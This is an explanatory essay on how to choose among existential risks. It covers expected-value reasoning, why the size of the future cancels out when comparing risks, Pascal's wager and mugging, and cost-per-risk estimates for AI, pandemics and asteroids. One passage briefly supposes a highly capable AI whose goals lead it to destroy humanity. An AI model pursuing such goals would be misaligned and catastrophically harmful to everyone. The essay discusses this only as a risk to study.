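# Choosing among existential risks when the argument for reducing them does not distinguish one from another

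## What existential risk is and why it has been argued to come first

An existential risk is a threat that could kill off humanity or permanently destroy most of its prospects. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have argued that reducing such risks deserves priority over almost any other cause, because the value of the whole human future depends on it. A reader can accept this argument and still not know which risk to work on. Artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids might each destroy the future, and money and time spent on one can't be spent on the others. Choosing among them requires a reason to favor one, and whether the general argument provides that reason depends on its exact terms and premises.

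### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to threats that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrifying, but humanity could recover from either, so Bostrom classes both as endurable. For the same reason, a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count as an existential risk.

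An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a threat that could cause such a catastrophe, and extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which humanity dies out. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that many writers use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. Two people quoting a figure for existential risk may therefore have different events in mind.

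The wider category is useful because people could survive a catastrophe and the loss might still rival extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three examples. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and technological civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people born afterwards live badly. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Extinction also would not necessarily be a loss if our descendants evolved into a different species with similar intelligence and capacity for well-being.

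Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks by their relation to "technological maturity", meaning productive capacity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity. It might survive but never reach it, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It might reach maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, which he calls flawed realization, for instance in a rich world run by machines that have no conscious experience. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a question of fact, but calling a future flawed requires a judgement about value.

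It is also hard to know at the time whether a loss is permanent. Greaves notes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure the regime would last, so if an existential catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, nobody could yet say whether one had happened. Greaves leans towards defining the term by the loss of expected value instead.

### From Parfit's three outcomes to Bostrom's arithmetic

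The general argument usually starts from the closing pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a larger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the second gap was much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

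Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, puts numbers on this. Suppose that peace means 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of human life. After the 99% war, the population drops from 8 billion to 80 million and takes at most a thousand years to recover, with a loss of a little under 8 trillion life-years. If the war kills everyone, all 10¹⁹ are lost. On these figures, the step from 99% to 100% is more than a million times worse than the step from peace to 99%. The result depends heavily on the survivors recovering, since a thousand bad years are a tiny fraction of a billion.

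Parfit said little about what follows for action. Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Until humanity settles other star systems, energy that could support enormous numbers of lives goes to waste, which is a reason to advance technology as fast as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, and no realistic policy would move the date of settlement by more than years or decades, whereas extinction would forfeit everything. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

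Comparisons of this kind rest on expected value. To find the expected value of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In Pettigrew's illustration, a donation to a charity that hands out malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, each of whom then lives another 70 years, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. That makes 0.9 × 700 = 630 life-years. The same sum given to a fund working against extinction lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million billion. With at least 9 × 10¹⁸ life-years at stake, that comes to 9,000. The second donation will almost certainly achieve nothing, and it still wins by a factor of fourteen. (Pettigrew made up the probabilities; the example shows how the reasoning works and is no evidence about real charities.)

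The best-known sum of this sort is in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Write V for the stakes, the value lost if the catastrophe happens, and Δp for the amount by which some action lowers its probability. The expected gain is Δp × V. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, so

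Δp × V = 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point, a change too small to detect, is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. That estimate is cautious because it counts only life on Earth. If humans settle beyond Earth, Bostrom puts the lower bound at 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans, and at 10⁵⁴ if minds can run on computers.

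Spelled out, the general argument looks like this:

1. Every good life adds to the value of the world, and adds the same amount whenever someone lives it.
2. If no existential catastrophe occurs, the good lives still to come will, in expectation, vastly outnumber those of people alive today.
3. An existential catastrophe would permanently destroy most of that value, whereas humanity would in time recover from lesser disasters.
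4. People can lower the probability of existential catastrophe by an amount that is not negligible next to the stakes.
5. When outcomes are uncertain, the better action is the one with the higher expected value.
6. Therefore, reducing existential risk has priority over most other ways of doing good.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

Philosophers call adding up lives regardless of date a total view, and not everyone holds one. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Greaves observes that it is then unclear how bad extinction is, because people who never exist cannot suffer from it. People who think relieving suffering matters far more than promoting happiness may doubt that extinction would be bad at all. Bostrom answers that other moral outlooks also condemn existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the human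 future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and many people feel a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. These seem to me to be weighty reasons, but they don't come with a multiplier of 10¹⁶, so they support taking existential risk seriously more clearly than they support putting it first.

The size of the future is also uncertain. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a civilisation facing high risk in every century cannot expect to have many centuries left to protect.

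Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to test the assumption that humanity would recover from a disaster short of extinction. If a disaster removes half the people and half of everything they work with, each survivor has as much land and machinery as before. Wages therefore stay the same, and economic models of family size give no reason for people to start having more children. The population stays indefinitely at half of what it would have been. Of the paper's three models, the population clearly recovers only in the Malthusian one, where natural resources limit its size. If the other models are right, saving lives and building up capital in ordinary ways could do as much for the long run, per dollar, as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates, and rightly,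 because the result holds only if whatever determines family size today continues to do so far into the future.

Pettigrew criticises expected value theory. A birdwatcher can visit one reserve and be sure of seeing 49 new species, or another with an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected value favours the gamble, 50 to 49. Pettigrew offers this as a case where the theory goes wrong because it ignores a person's attitude to risk, and argues that moral decisions should lean towards risk aversion. But efforts to prevent extinction also make a long and miserable future slightly more likely. A sufficiently risk-averse person would give that possibility so much weight that the argument for preventing extinction would become an argument for hastening it. Pettigrew expects many people to find this troubling. Some will take it as a reason to distrust the risk-averse rule.

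Bostrom condensed the general argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Bostrom points out that some chance of catastrophe remains whatever anyone does, so maximin would have us enjoy the present as if catastrophe were certain. He recommends maxipok mainly as a guide to setting priorities, because there are moral ends other than avoiding catastrophe. Critics add that futures vary too much in value to be sorted simply by whether they contain a catastrophe.

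### The threats on the usual list

Maxipok does not refer to any particular threat. In practice, people keep discussing the same few. The likelihood of each is a separate question and is much disputed.

An AI system far more capable than people might have goals that lead it to destroy humanity. Bostrom's example from 2002 is a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. An engineered pandemic could combine easy transmission with a death rate that natural diseases seldom reach. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain with 100% mortality. Air travel, the food trade and crowded cities now help natural pandemics spread. A nuclear war could fill the sky with smoke, ruin harvests and bring down civilisation even where no bomb fell. According to *The case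 for reducing existential risks*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, climate change looks unlikely to kill everyone directly, but it could unsettle the world enough to worsen other dangers, including war. An asteroid would probably have to be more than a kilometre across, and perhaps three to ten, to end human life. A supervolcano could throw up enough ash and gas to cool the planet and cause famine on every continent.

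### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone can say directly what one more dollar does to the probability of nuclear war. A common way round the difficulty is to split the question into three that are easier to guess at. Holden Karnofsky devised the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the definitions:

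- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors together cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose the world spends $1 million a year on a problem, each percentage point of the problem solved saves ten lives, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.05 of a point. One extra dollar is a 0.0001% increase, so it saves 10 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 lives, or one life for every $20,000. If the world were already spending $100 million and the other two numbers were the same, saving a life would cost $2 million. Solving an existential risk completely means reducing the probability of that catastrophe to zero, so the risk's importance is roughly its current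 probability multiplied by V.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls its factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. It measures solvability by the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Because this fraction is an expected value, a project with a 10% chance of solving everything gets the same score as one certain to solve a tenth.

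Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s, which would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest programmes now need around $3,000, because organisations such as Gavi have largely taken up the vaccination work. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) states the condition mathematically. If progress X grows with the logarithm of the work W already done, so that X = a log W, then the next unit of work yields a/W, and a newcomer to a field with ten times the effort makes a tenth of the progress. If progress instead rises linearly with work, the thousandth researcher achieves as much as the first, and neglectedness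 is no reason to choose a field.

The scores also depend on how broadly one defines a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. Among existential risks, preventing engineered pandemics looks well funded if one counts all public health spending, but almost unfunded if one counts only work aimed at the very worst pathogens. Either definition is defensible if one uses it to estimate both importance and spending.

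## Why the argument does not rank one existential risk above another

Reducing an existential risk looks valuable because V is so large, but V is the same for every risk that could end the future. When a funder compares two such risks, V appears on both sides and cancels.

### How the stakes cancel

Suppose that a fixed sum of money, spent on risk i, lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by Δpᵢ. The expected value of spending it there is Δpᵢ × V. To compare risk 1 with risk 2, divide one expected value by the other:

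(Δp₁ × V) ÷ (Δp₂ × V) = Δp₁ ÷ Δp₂

The money does more good against risk 1 whenever Δp₁ is larger than Δp₂, however large the future, V, is. A funder who is unsure whether the future holds 10¹⁰ lives or 10³² can use the expected number as V, and it cancels too. The derivation assumes that V is finite and positive, and that each catastrophe would cause the same loss. The second assumption is open to doubt, since some catastrophes would leave survivors and others would not.

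Take a foundation with $10 million and three places to spend it. Programme A would lower the probability of one existential catastrophe by one in ten billion. Programme B works on a different catastrophe and would lower its probability by three in ten billion. A health programme would save 3,000 lives for certain. (The numbers are fictitious.) Here are the expected lives saved for three sizes of V:

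| Lives at stake (V) | Programme A | Programme B | Health programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰, a little more than everyone alive today | 1 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 10¹⁶, Bostrom's cautious figure | 1 million | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 10²², a million times more | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 3,000 |

If only the present population is at stake, the health programme is far better than either A or B. Programme B overtakes it once V passes 10¹³ lives, and programme A once V passes 3 × 10¹³. V therefore determines whether reducing an existential risk is better than doing something else, but it doesn't affect the ranking of A and B, because B is exactly three times as good as A at every value of V. A larger V does make it more important to pick the right risk, since the loss from choosing A instead of B grows from two lives in the top row to two trillion in the bottom one.

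Maxipok already ranks programmes this way, because V does not appear in the rule. The cancellation also makes some disputes about population ethics matter less. Someone who counts only people alive today and someone who counts everyone who might ever live will disagree about the health programme, but they will agree that B is better than A if each thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad.

Δp is the amount by which spending reduces the probability of the catastrophe, not the probability itself. A one-in-a-million risk with a cheap remedy may therefore have a larger Δp than a one-in-ten risk that no amount of money can reduce, since the latter's Δp is zero.

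### Two opposite mistakes

The general argument does not favor any particular risk, though it is easy to use as if it did. A speaker might describe the enormous number of people who could live, point out that an engineered pandemic could prevent all of those lives, and conclude that pandemics should come first. The same reasoning would work equally well for asteroids. Pandemics and asteroids cannot both come first, so the reasoning must be missing a premise about Δp.

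Eevee (2022) raised this problem about AI in *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. People concerned with the long-run future, Eevee observed, were putting a lot of money and talent into AI safety and biosecurity, and much less into countering threats such as disinformation or war between great powers. Many of them seemed to believe that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, was more dangerous than anything else. Eevee replied that the arguments on offer showed at most that the risk from AI was big, not that it was bigger than every other risk.

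One commenter thought Eevee was asking for too much. The commenter argued that if one person reports that a coin has two sides and another reports that a die has six, we can conclude that tails is more likely than rolling a one, even if the two people worked separately. Eevee answered that coins and dice are simple mathematical objects, whereas estimates of existential risk rest on "sketchy numerical assumptions". Separate estimates can be enough to rank two risks, but only if the gap between the estimates is larger than the error in either one.

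Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had no strong view on which risk was largest but still thought AI alignment was the most valuable one to work on, leaving aside individual skills. Shah argued that the risk is at least comparable to others, that it may be a single technical problem with a single solution, and that it was extremely neglected, but conceded that there were also reasons to expect it to be less tractable. Another commenter thought that people with policy skills should work on pandemics, where it was much clearer what governments should change. These are the right kind of reasons for choosing among risks, whether or not they were correct in 2022 or are correct now, and none of them depends on how many people might live in the future.

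Equal stakes also do not imply equal priority. Even if every existential catastrophe would cause the same loss V, the ratio between Δp₁ and Δp₂ could be anything. Suppose the foundation splits its $10 million evenly, and that half the money achieves half the effect. It then lowers the probability of catastrophe by two in ten billion, instead of the three it could achieve by spending everything on the risk it can reduce more. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the even split saves a million fewer lives in expectation. There can be good reasons to divide a budget, for example if the first few million dollars spent on each problem reduce the risk most, but these reasons also depend on Δp.

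This mistake is tempting because "V gives no reason to favour either" is easily confused with "there is no reason to favour either". Similarly, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal held that reason cannot decide whether God exists, and so at one point treated the chances as even. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this "a monstrous premiss". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* points out, a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that does not give it a 50% chance of winning. People also know something about existential risks. Shah noted that nuclear weapons have existed for a while without causing an existential catastrophe, which puts a rough upper limit on the danger they pose. An AI system that nobody has built yet has no such record.

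### Matthews's wizard

If V counts in favour of reducing every real threat, it also counts in favour of reducing imaginary ones. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this point in Vox in August 2015. According to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, he had just been to an effective altruism conference and left worried, largely because of how people there treated AI. He was criticising the use of Bostrom's largest estimate of the size of the future, 10⁵⁴ life-years. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the passage, in which Bostrom gives that figure "a mere 1% chance of being correct".

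*My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes a thought experiment from Matthews. A wizard tells you that humans will go extinct unless you pay $10 for a magic spell. You think the chance that this is true is far below one in a trillion. By expected-value reasoning, you should still pay, because in expectation you are saving 10³² lives. Matthews concluded that one could use the same logic to defend just about anything.

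This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a large V is enough, but it is weaker against someone who compares Δp. Ten dollars is a millionth of the foundation's budget, so if results are proportional to spending, giving it to programme A would reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁶. That is tiny but still far larger than the chance Matthews gives the wizard, so someone who accepts the general argument has a better use for the $10. The wizard offers to prevent the same loss as programme A, so a larger number of future lives would not change this comparison.

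The wizard still beats the health programme, where $10 saves 0.003 of a life. Most people find that absurd, but if a premise is at fault, it is that the action with the higher expected value is always better. Philosophers call the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest good for certain "fanaticism". Hájek and Jackson survey the attempts to avoid it in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero. Petra Kosonen argues that anyone who does so will accept a series of bets guaranteed to lose money, and Hayden Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than its alternatives. Hájek and Jackson leave the question open.

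Rounding down would not help the foundation choose between its two programmes. If it treats any change below one in a billion as zero, A and B are equally worthless. If it sets the threshold at two in ten billion, only B is worth anything, but B already ranked higher without rounding.

### Pascal's wager and the tie between infinities

Matthews called the wizard's offer "Pascal's Mugging", a name that refers to a much older argument. Pascal held that a person who doubts whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, the believer gains eternal happiness, to which Pascal gave infinite value. Every other outcome is worth some finite amount. Write p for the probability that God exists and f for the value of having believed in a God who does not. The expected value of belief is

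p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

and the expected value of unbelief is finite. The size of p makes no difference, provided that it is above zero. That is the attraction of the wager, and also the source of its worst problems.

Denis Diderot raised the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager in 1746: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons, Sunni Muslims, and the worshippers of Kali and of Odin. James Cargile pointed out that for every real number x, one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. If each of these gods has some chance of existing and rewards its own followers with eternal bliss, then every faith has infinite expected value, and Pascal's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over another. The pandemic-and-asteroid example has the same form, with threats in place of faiths.

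Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a problem with Pascal's wager that arises even with a single god. If you toss a coin and resolve to believe only if it lands heads, your plan has the same expected value as simply believing, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true if you resolve to believe only if your ticket wins a lottery with a million entries. Philosophers call such plans "mixed strategies". Even someone who ignores Pascal has some small chance of ending up a believer, so ignoring him also has infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a "many-way tie for first place".

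Suppose that the human future were infinitely valuable. A policy that gave humanity a 90% chance of survival would have an expected value of 0.9 × ∞, which is ∞, and one that gave it a 10% chance would have an expected value of 0.1 × ∞, which is also ∞. Doing nothing would have the same infinite expected value, as long as it left some chance of survival. Infinite stakes would therefore make it impossible to rank one existential risk above another, or to say that reducing any of them was better than doing nothing.

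Bradley Monton defends Pascal by arguing that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started, so whatever made it rational to toss the coin the first time makes it rational to toss it again. If you keep tossing, you will become a believer with probability 1. Robertson showed in 2012 that this fails if the odds worsen quickly enough. For example, if you roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, the chance of ever rolling a one is only a half. Monton's reply does not work for extinction, because it requires the loser to survive to toss again.

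In 1994 George Schlesinger suggested breaking the tie between options with infinite expected value by choosing the one with the highest probability of winning the prize. Applied to existential risk, this rule favours the programme that most raises the probability that humanity survives, which is the one with the largest Δp. The rule gives the same ranking for infinite stakes as the cancellation gives for finite ones. For finite stakes the ranking follows from the arithmetic, but for infinite stakes Schlesinger has to add the rule as a further premise, one that Pascal's own text does not contain.

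Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers ask us to choose between a 0.9 chance of an infinite good and a 0.1 chance of the same good. We should obviously take the 0.9 chance. Hájek and Jackson add that probability ought to matter more when the prize is infinite, because so much more is at stake. In the usual arithmetic of infinity, however, both chances have the same infinite expected value. One can switch to a kind of infinity that shrinks when multiplied by a half, but it would presumably also grow when something is added to it. Something could then be better than salvation, which Pascal thought was the best thing possible.

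The argument for reducing existential risk needs only a very large finite value, not an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson explain that a finite reward is enough even for a version of Pascal's wager. The wager is addressed to a finite number of people, so among those who give God some chance of existing, someone gives the lowest. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade the others too. With a finite reward, tossing a coin is worse than believing outright. Similarly, if the foundation tosses a coin to choose between its programmes, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by two in ten billion on average, and would do better to pick B.

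Probabilities can break a tie only if people know them well enough. In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva considers someone whose confidence in God is a range. Schlesinger's rule then cannot answer the mixed-strategies objection to the wager, though making the reward finite can under certain conditions. Estimates of Δp are mostly ranges too. If programme A lowers the probability of catastrophe by between one and five in ten billion, and programme B by between two and four in ten billion, the funder still has no ranking, although finite stakes make one possible in principle.

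### Precaution against two catastrophes at once

Some writers treat the loss of humanity as infinitely bad. Hájek and Jackson mention Anthony Kenny, who in 1985 gave worldwide nuclear war an infinite negative value, and Derek Leben, who argued in 2020 that the chance of an infinite loss from AI outweighs the benefits of pursuing it. Under the related precautionary principle, people should take measures against a possible harm even when they are not certain it will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums this up as "better safe than sorry".

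In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson applied the many-gods objection to one version of the precautionary principle, as *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains. Manson held that every version specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence connecting some activity with that harm, and a remedy. When the harm is "catastrophe" and the standard of evidence is "for all anyone knows, it could happen", the result is what Manson called the catastrophe principle, which requires the remedy whenever disaster is merely possible. But it is always possible that the remedy will also lead to disaster, so the principle also forbids the remedy.

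Manson's example is climate policy. High emissions might cause a catastrophe, but cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist regimes to power, which might start a thermonuclear war. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) describes nearly the same dilemma, in which either choice could lead to extinction, and compares it to Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection. The philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed giving more weight to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss", but this does not help when both prophecies are of doom.

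Turner and Hartzell see a difficulty with the obvious repair, which is to require better evidence before the precautionary principle applies. Its supporters introduced the principle for cases where the science is uncertain, and the more evidence it requires, the fewer of those cases it covers. This is a problem for a rule meant to work without probabilities. Someone willing to use rough probabilities can avoid it by asking which path is more likely to end in disaster, since a person can have grounds for an answer without proof.

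Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, uses probabilities to choose among the risks. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that a small chance of extreme warming could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy because the losses would be so great. William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that anyone who reasoned like this would drown in "a sea of anxiety" about endless disasters, each infinitely bad. Rendall replies that the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so the probabilities still matter. Either raising or cutting emissions could leave humanity permanently impoverished, but raising them is much more likely to, and the mechanism is well understood. Cutting them might lead to depression, militarism and then nuclear war, but this is no more than a possibility. On this view, people need to worry about only the small number of threats for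 which they have real grounds to think one course more dangerous than another.

### Many muggers

Finite stakes raise a different problem, because a swindler can name any finite stakes he likes. In "Pascal's Mugging", a story Eliezer Yudkowsky invented in 2007 and Bostrom retold in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day, so Pascal hands it over.

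Comparing Δp is enough to deal with Matthews's wizard because he offers to prevent extinction, as does every serious programme, so V is the same for all of them. It is not enough to deal with the mugger, who makes up his own V. If Pascal thinks the promise is less likely than the mugger had hoped, the mugger can promise more.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the story. A stranger steps out of the shadows and suggests that if Pascal refuses, one of the mugger's companions might be so impressed that she would give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for nothing. Pascal has no reason to think this any less likely than the mugger's own story, ridiculous as it sounds. There may be many muggers in the alley, just as there may be many gods, and their offers cancel out.

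The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let p be the chance of receiving the reward V if Pascal pays, q the chance of receiving it if he refuses, and w the value of the wallet. Paying is worth pV − w and refusing is worth qV, so the advantage of paying is

(p − q) × V − w.

If p and q are equal, Pascal loses his wallet and gains nothing, however large V is. The difference p − q, which corresponds to Δp, is how much more likely the good outcome becomes if he pays. This difference matters, but the mugger has directed all of Pascal's attention to p.

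On this account, Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer because an equally likely possibility offsets it, not because the chance is small. Hiller and Hasan still want Pascal to take ordinary small risks seriously. A single car journey adds very slightly to the harm from climate change, and there is no matching possibility that staying at home would do the same. Pascal also has reason to step back from the mugger, because that makes a blow to the head less likely.

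The weak point is the assumption that p and q are equal. The mugger protests that giving his word should count for something. If it makes p larger than q by even one part in 10³⁰, a big enough promise brings the problem back. Yudkowsky did not think appealing to opposite possibilities solved the puzzle. Hiller and Hasan answer that the request itself is evidence against the mugger, because a being with such powers would hardly need someone's wallet. They admit that if the two sides did not balance, perhaps Pascal should pay. That concession seems right, and it means their reply depends on the judgement that neither side is likelier.

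For existential risk, the reply works best as a test of which programmes belong in the comparison. A programme doesn't pass just because the risk it addresses has extinction as its worst case. The wizard probably fails, because paying him might save the world but, as far as anyone can tell, refusing him is just as likely to save it, so his Δp is zero. A programme to find asteroids passes, because nobody has an equally good reason to think that looking for asteroids makes an impact more likely. In between are proposals so speculative that people cannot tell whether they would raise or lower the danger. Hiller and Hasan themselves think that some of the tiny risks to future people that philosophers discuss do cancel out, though they leave the argument for another occasion.

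### A defect or only a limit

Diderot's remark about the Imam is a strong objection to Pascal because Catholicism and Islam exclude each other, so an argument that supports adopting both is flawed. Preventing pandemics and preventing nuclear war can both matter enormously, even though they compete for money. The general argument would have the same flaw only if its conclusion were that some particular risk came first, and none of its premises is about a particular risk. The case for medical research is likewise no weaker for leaving open whether to study cancer or malaria.

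Manson's example poses a more serious problem because the remedy for one catastrophe might cause another. If we consider each threat separately, the general argument supports both cutting emissions and not cutting them. We can resolve this conflict by defining Δp as the change in the probability of existential catastrophe from all sources combined. A policy that makes one catastrophe less likely and another more likely by the same amount then has a Δp of zero. This definition keeps the argument consistent but makes Δp harder to estimate.

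The failure to rank is a limit of the argument and not a defect, but people easily overlook it, and the arithmetic helps to explain why. An existential-risk programme beats the health programme if Δp exceeds a minimum value. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that minimum is 3,000 ÷ 10¹⁶, or three in ten trillion. With 10²² lives at stake, it is a million times lower. The larger the future, the less anyone has to know about Δp to accept the general argument, until almost any guess is high enough. But a larger future does not reduce how much they have to know to choose between programmes A and B.

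## How much risk a dollar or a career removes

To rank two existential risks, a funder has to estimate Δp for each. Nobody can measure Δp in a controlled trial, because there is only one world, so the usual method is to apply the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework without V. The funder then estimates how likely the catastrophe is, what share of that probability effort can remove, and how much effort the risk already receives.

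### The formula and its units

Let P be the probability of the catastrophe over some period, say a century, and R the amount the world will spend against it in that time. Let e be the percentage by which P falls when R rises by 1%. One more dollar then lowers the probability by

Δp = P × e ÷ R.

P and e are pure numbers and R is in dollars, so the result is a probability per dollar.

Suppose risk A has a 10% chance of ending the future and the world spends $10 billion on reducing it. Risk B has a 0.1% chance and gets $10 million. For both, a 1% rise in spending removes a tenth of a percent of the risk, so e is 0.1.

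- Risk A: 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹² per dollar
- Risk B: 0.001 × 0.1 ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹¹ per dollar

A is a hundred times as likely as B, yet the next dollar reduces risk ten times as much if spent on B. This advantage shrinks as spending on B grows and, if e stays at 0.1, disappears at about $80 million. Spending on B can reduce total risk by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so most of the money may be better spent elsewhere even if the next dollar should go to B.

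The formula also works for careers, with R counted in people. If 1,000 people work on a risk with a P of 1% and an e of 0.1, one more person lowers P by 0.01 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. This assumes the newcomer is an average member of the field, so it can be badly wrong for someone whose personal fit is unusually good or poor.

If a programme costs C dollars and removes a share s of a risk with probability P, each dollar reduces that probability by P × s ÷ C.

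### What $100 buys against three risks

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes estimates of this kind for AI, pandemics and asteroids, to show that money spent on the far future does more good than malaria bed nets, which save about 0.025 of a life per $100. The paper gives enough of its inputs for readers to rank the three risks, though that was not its purpose. Its main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴, and its most restricted estimate is 10¹⁴.

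| | AI | Pandemics | Remaining large asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe this century (P) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Share removed (s) | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Cost (C) | $1 billion | $250 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Δp per $100 | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Lives per $100 if V is 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| Lives per $100 if V is 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

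For a given risk, dividing the lives in either of the last two rows by V gives the same Δp, so the differences between the risks come entirely from Δp. Assuming a smaller future puts pandemics and asteroids below bed nets, but AI is still about 5,500 times ahead of pandemics, and pandemics are about 650 times ahead of asteroids.

Those two gaps have different causes. The programme to prevent asteroid impacts costs about a two-hundredth as much as the pandemic one and removes five times the share of the risk it targets, but it comes last because that risk is nearly 700,000 times smaller. Between AI and pandemics, the difference in P accounts for a factor of only 22. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the cost, since Greaves and MacAskill assume that removing a hundredth of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics.

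### Where the numbers come from

The pandemic inputs come from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The World Bank estimated that spending $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of such protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because a pathogen able to kill everyone would probably have been designed to evade medical countermeasures.

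"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" divides the cost of reducing biological extinction risk by the expected number of life-years saved (Δp × V). It estimates the risk in three ways: from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, from data on laboratory accidents, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. The estimates for a century range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, which puts the cost of saving a life-year anywhere from about $1,600 down to about 12 cents. Greaves and MacAskill left out the survey, which gave the highest risk, and averaged the estimates from the other two methods to get 1 in 22,000.

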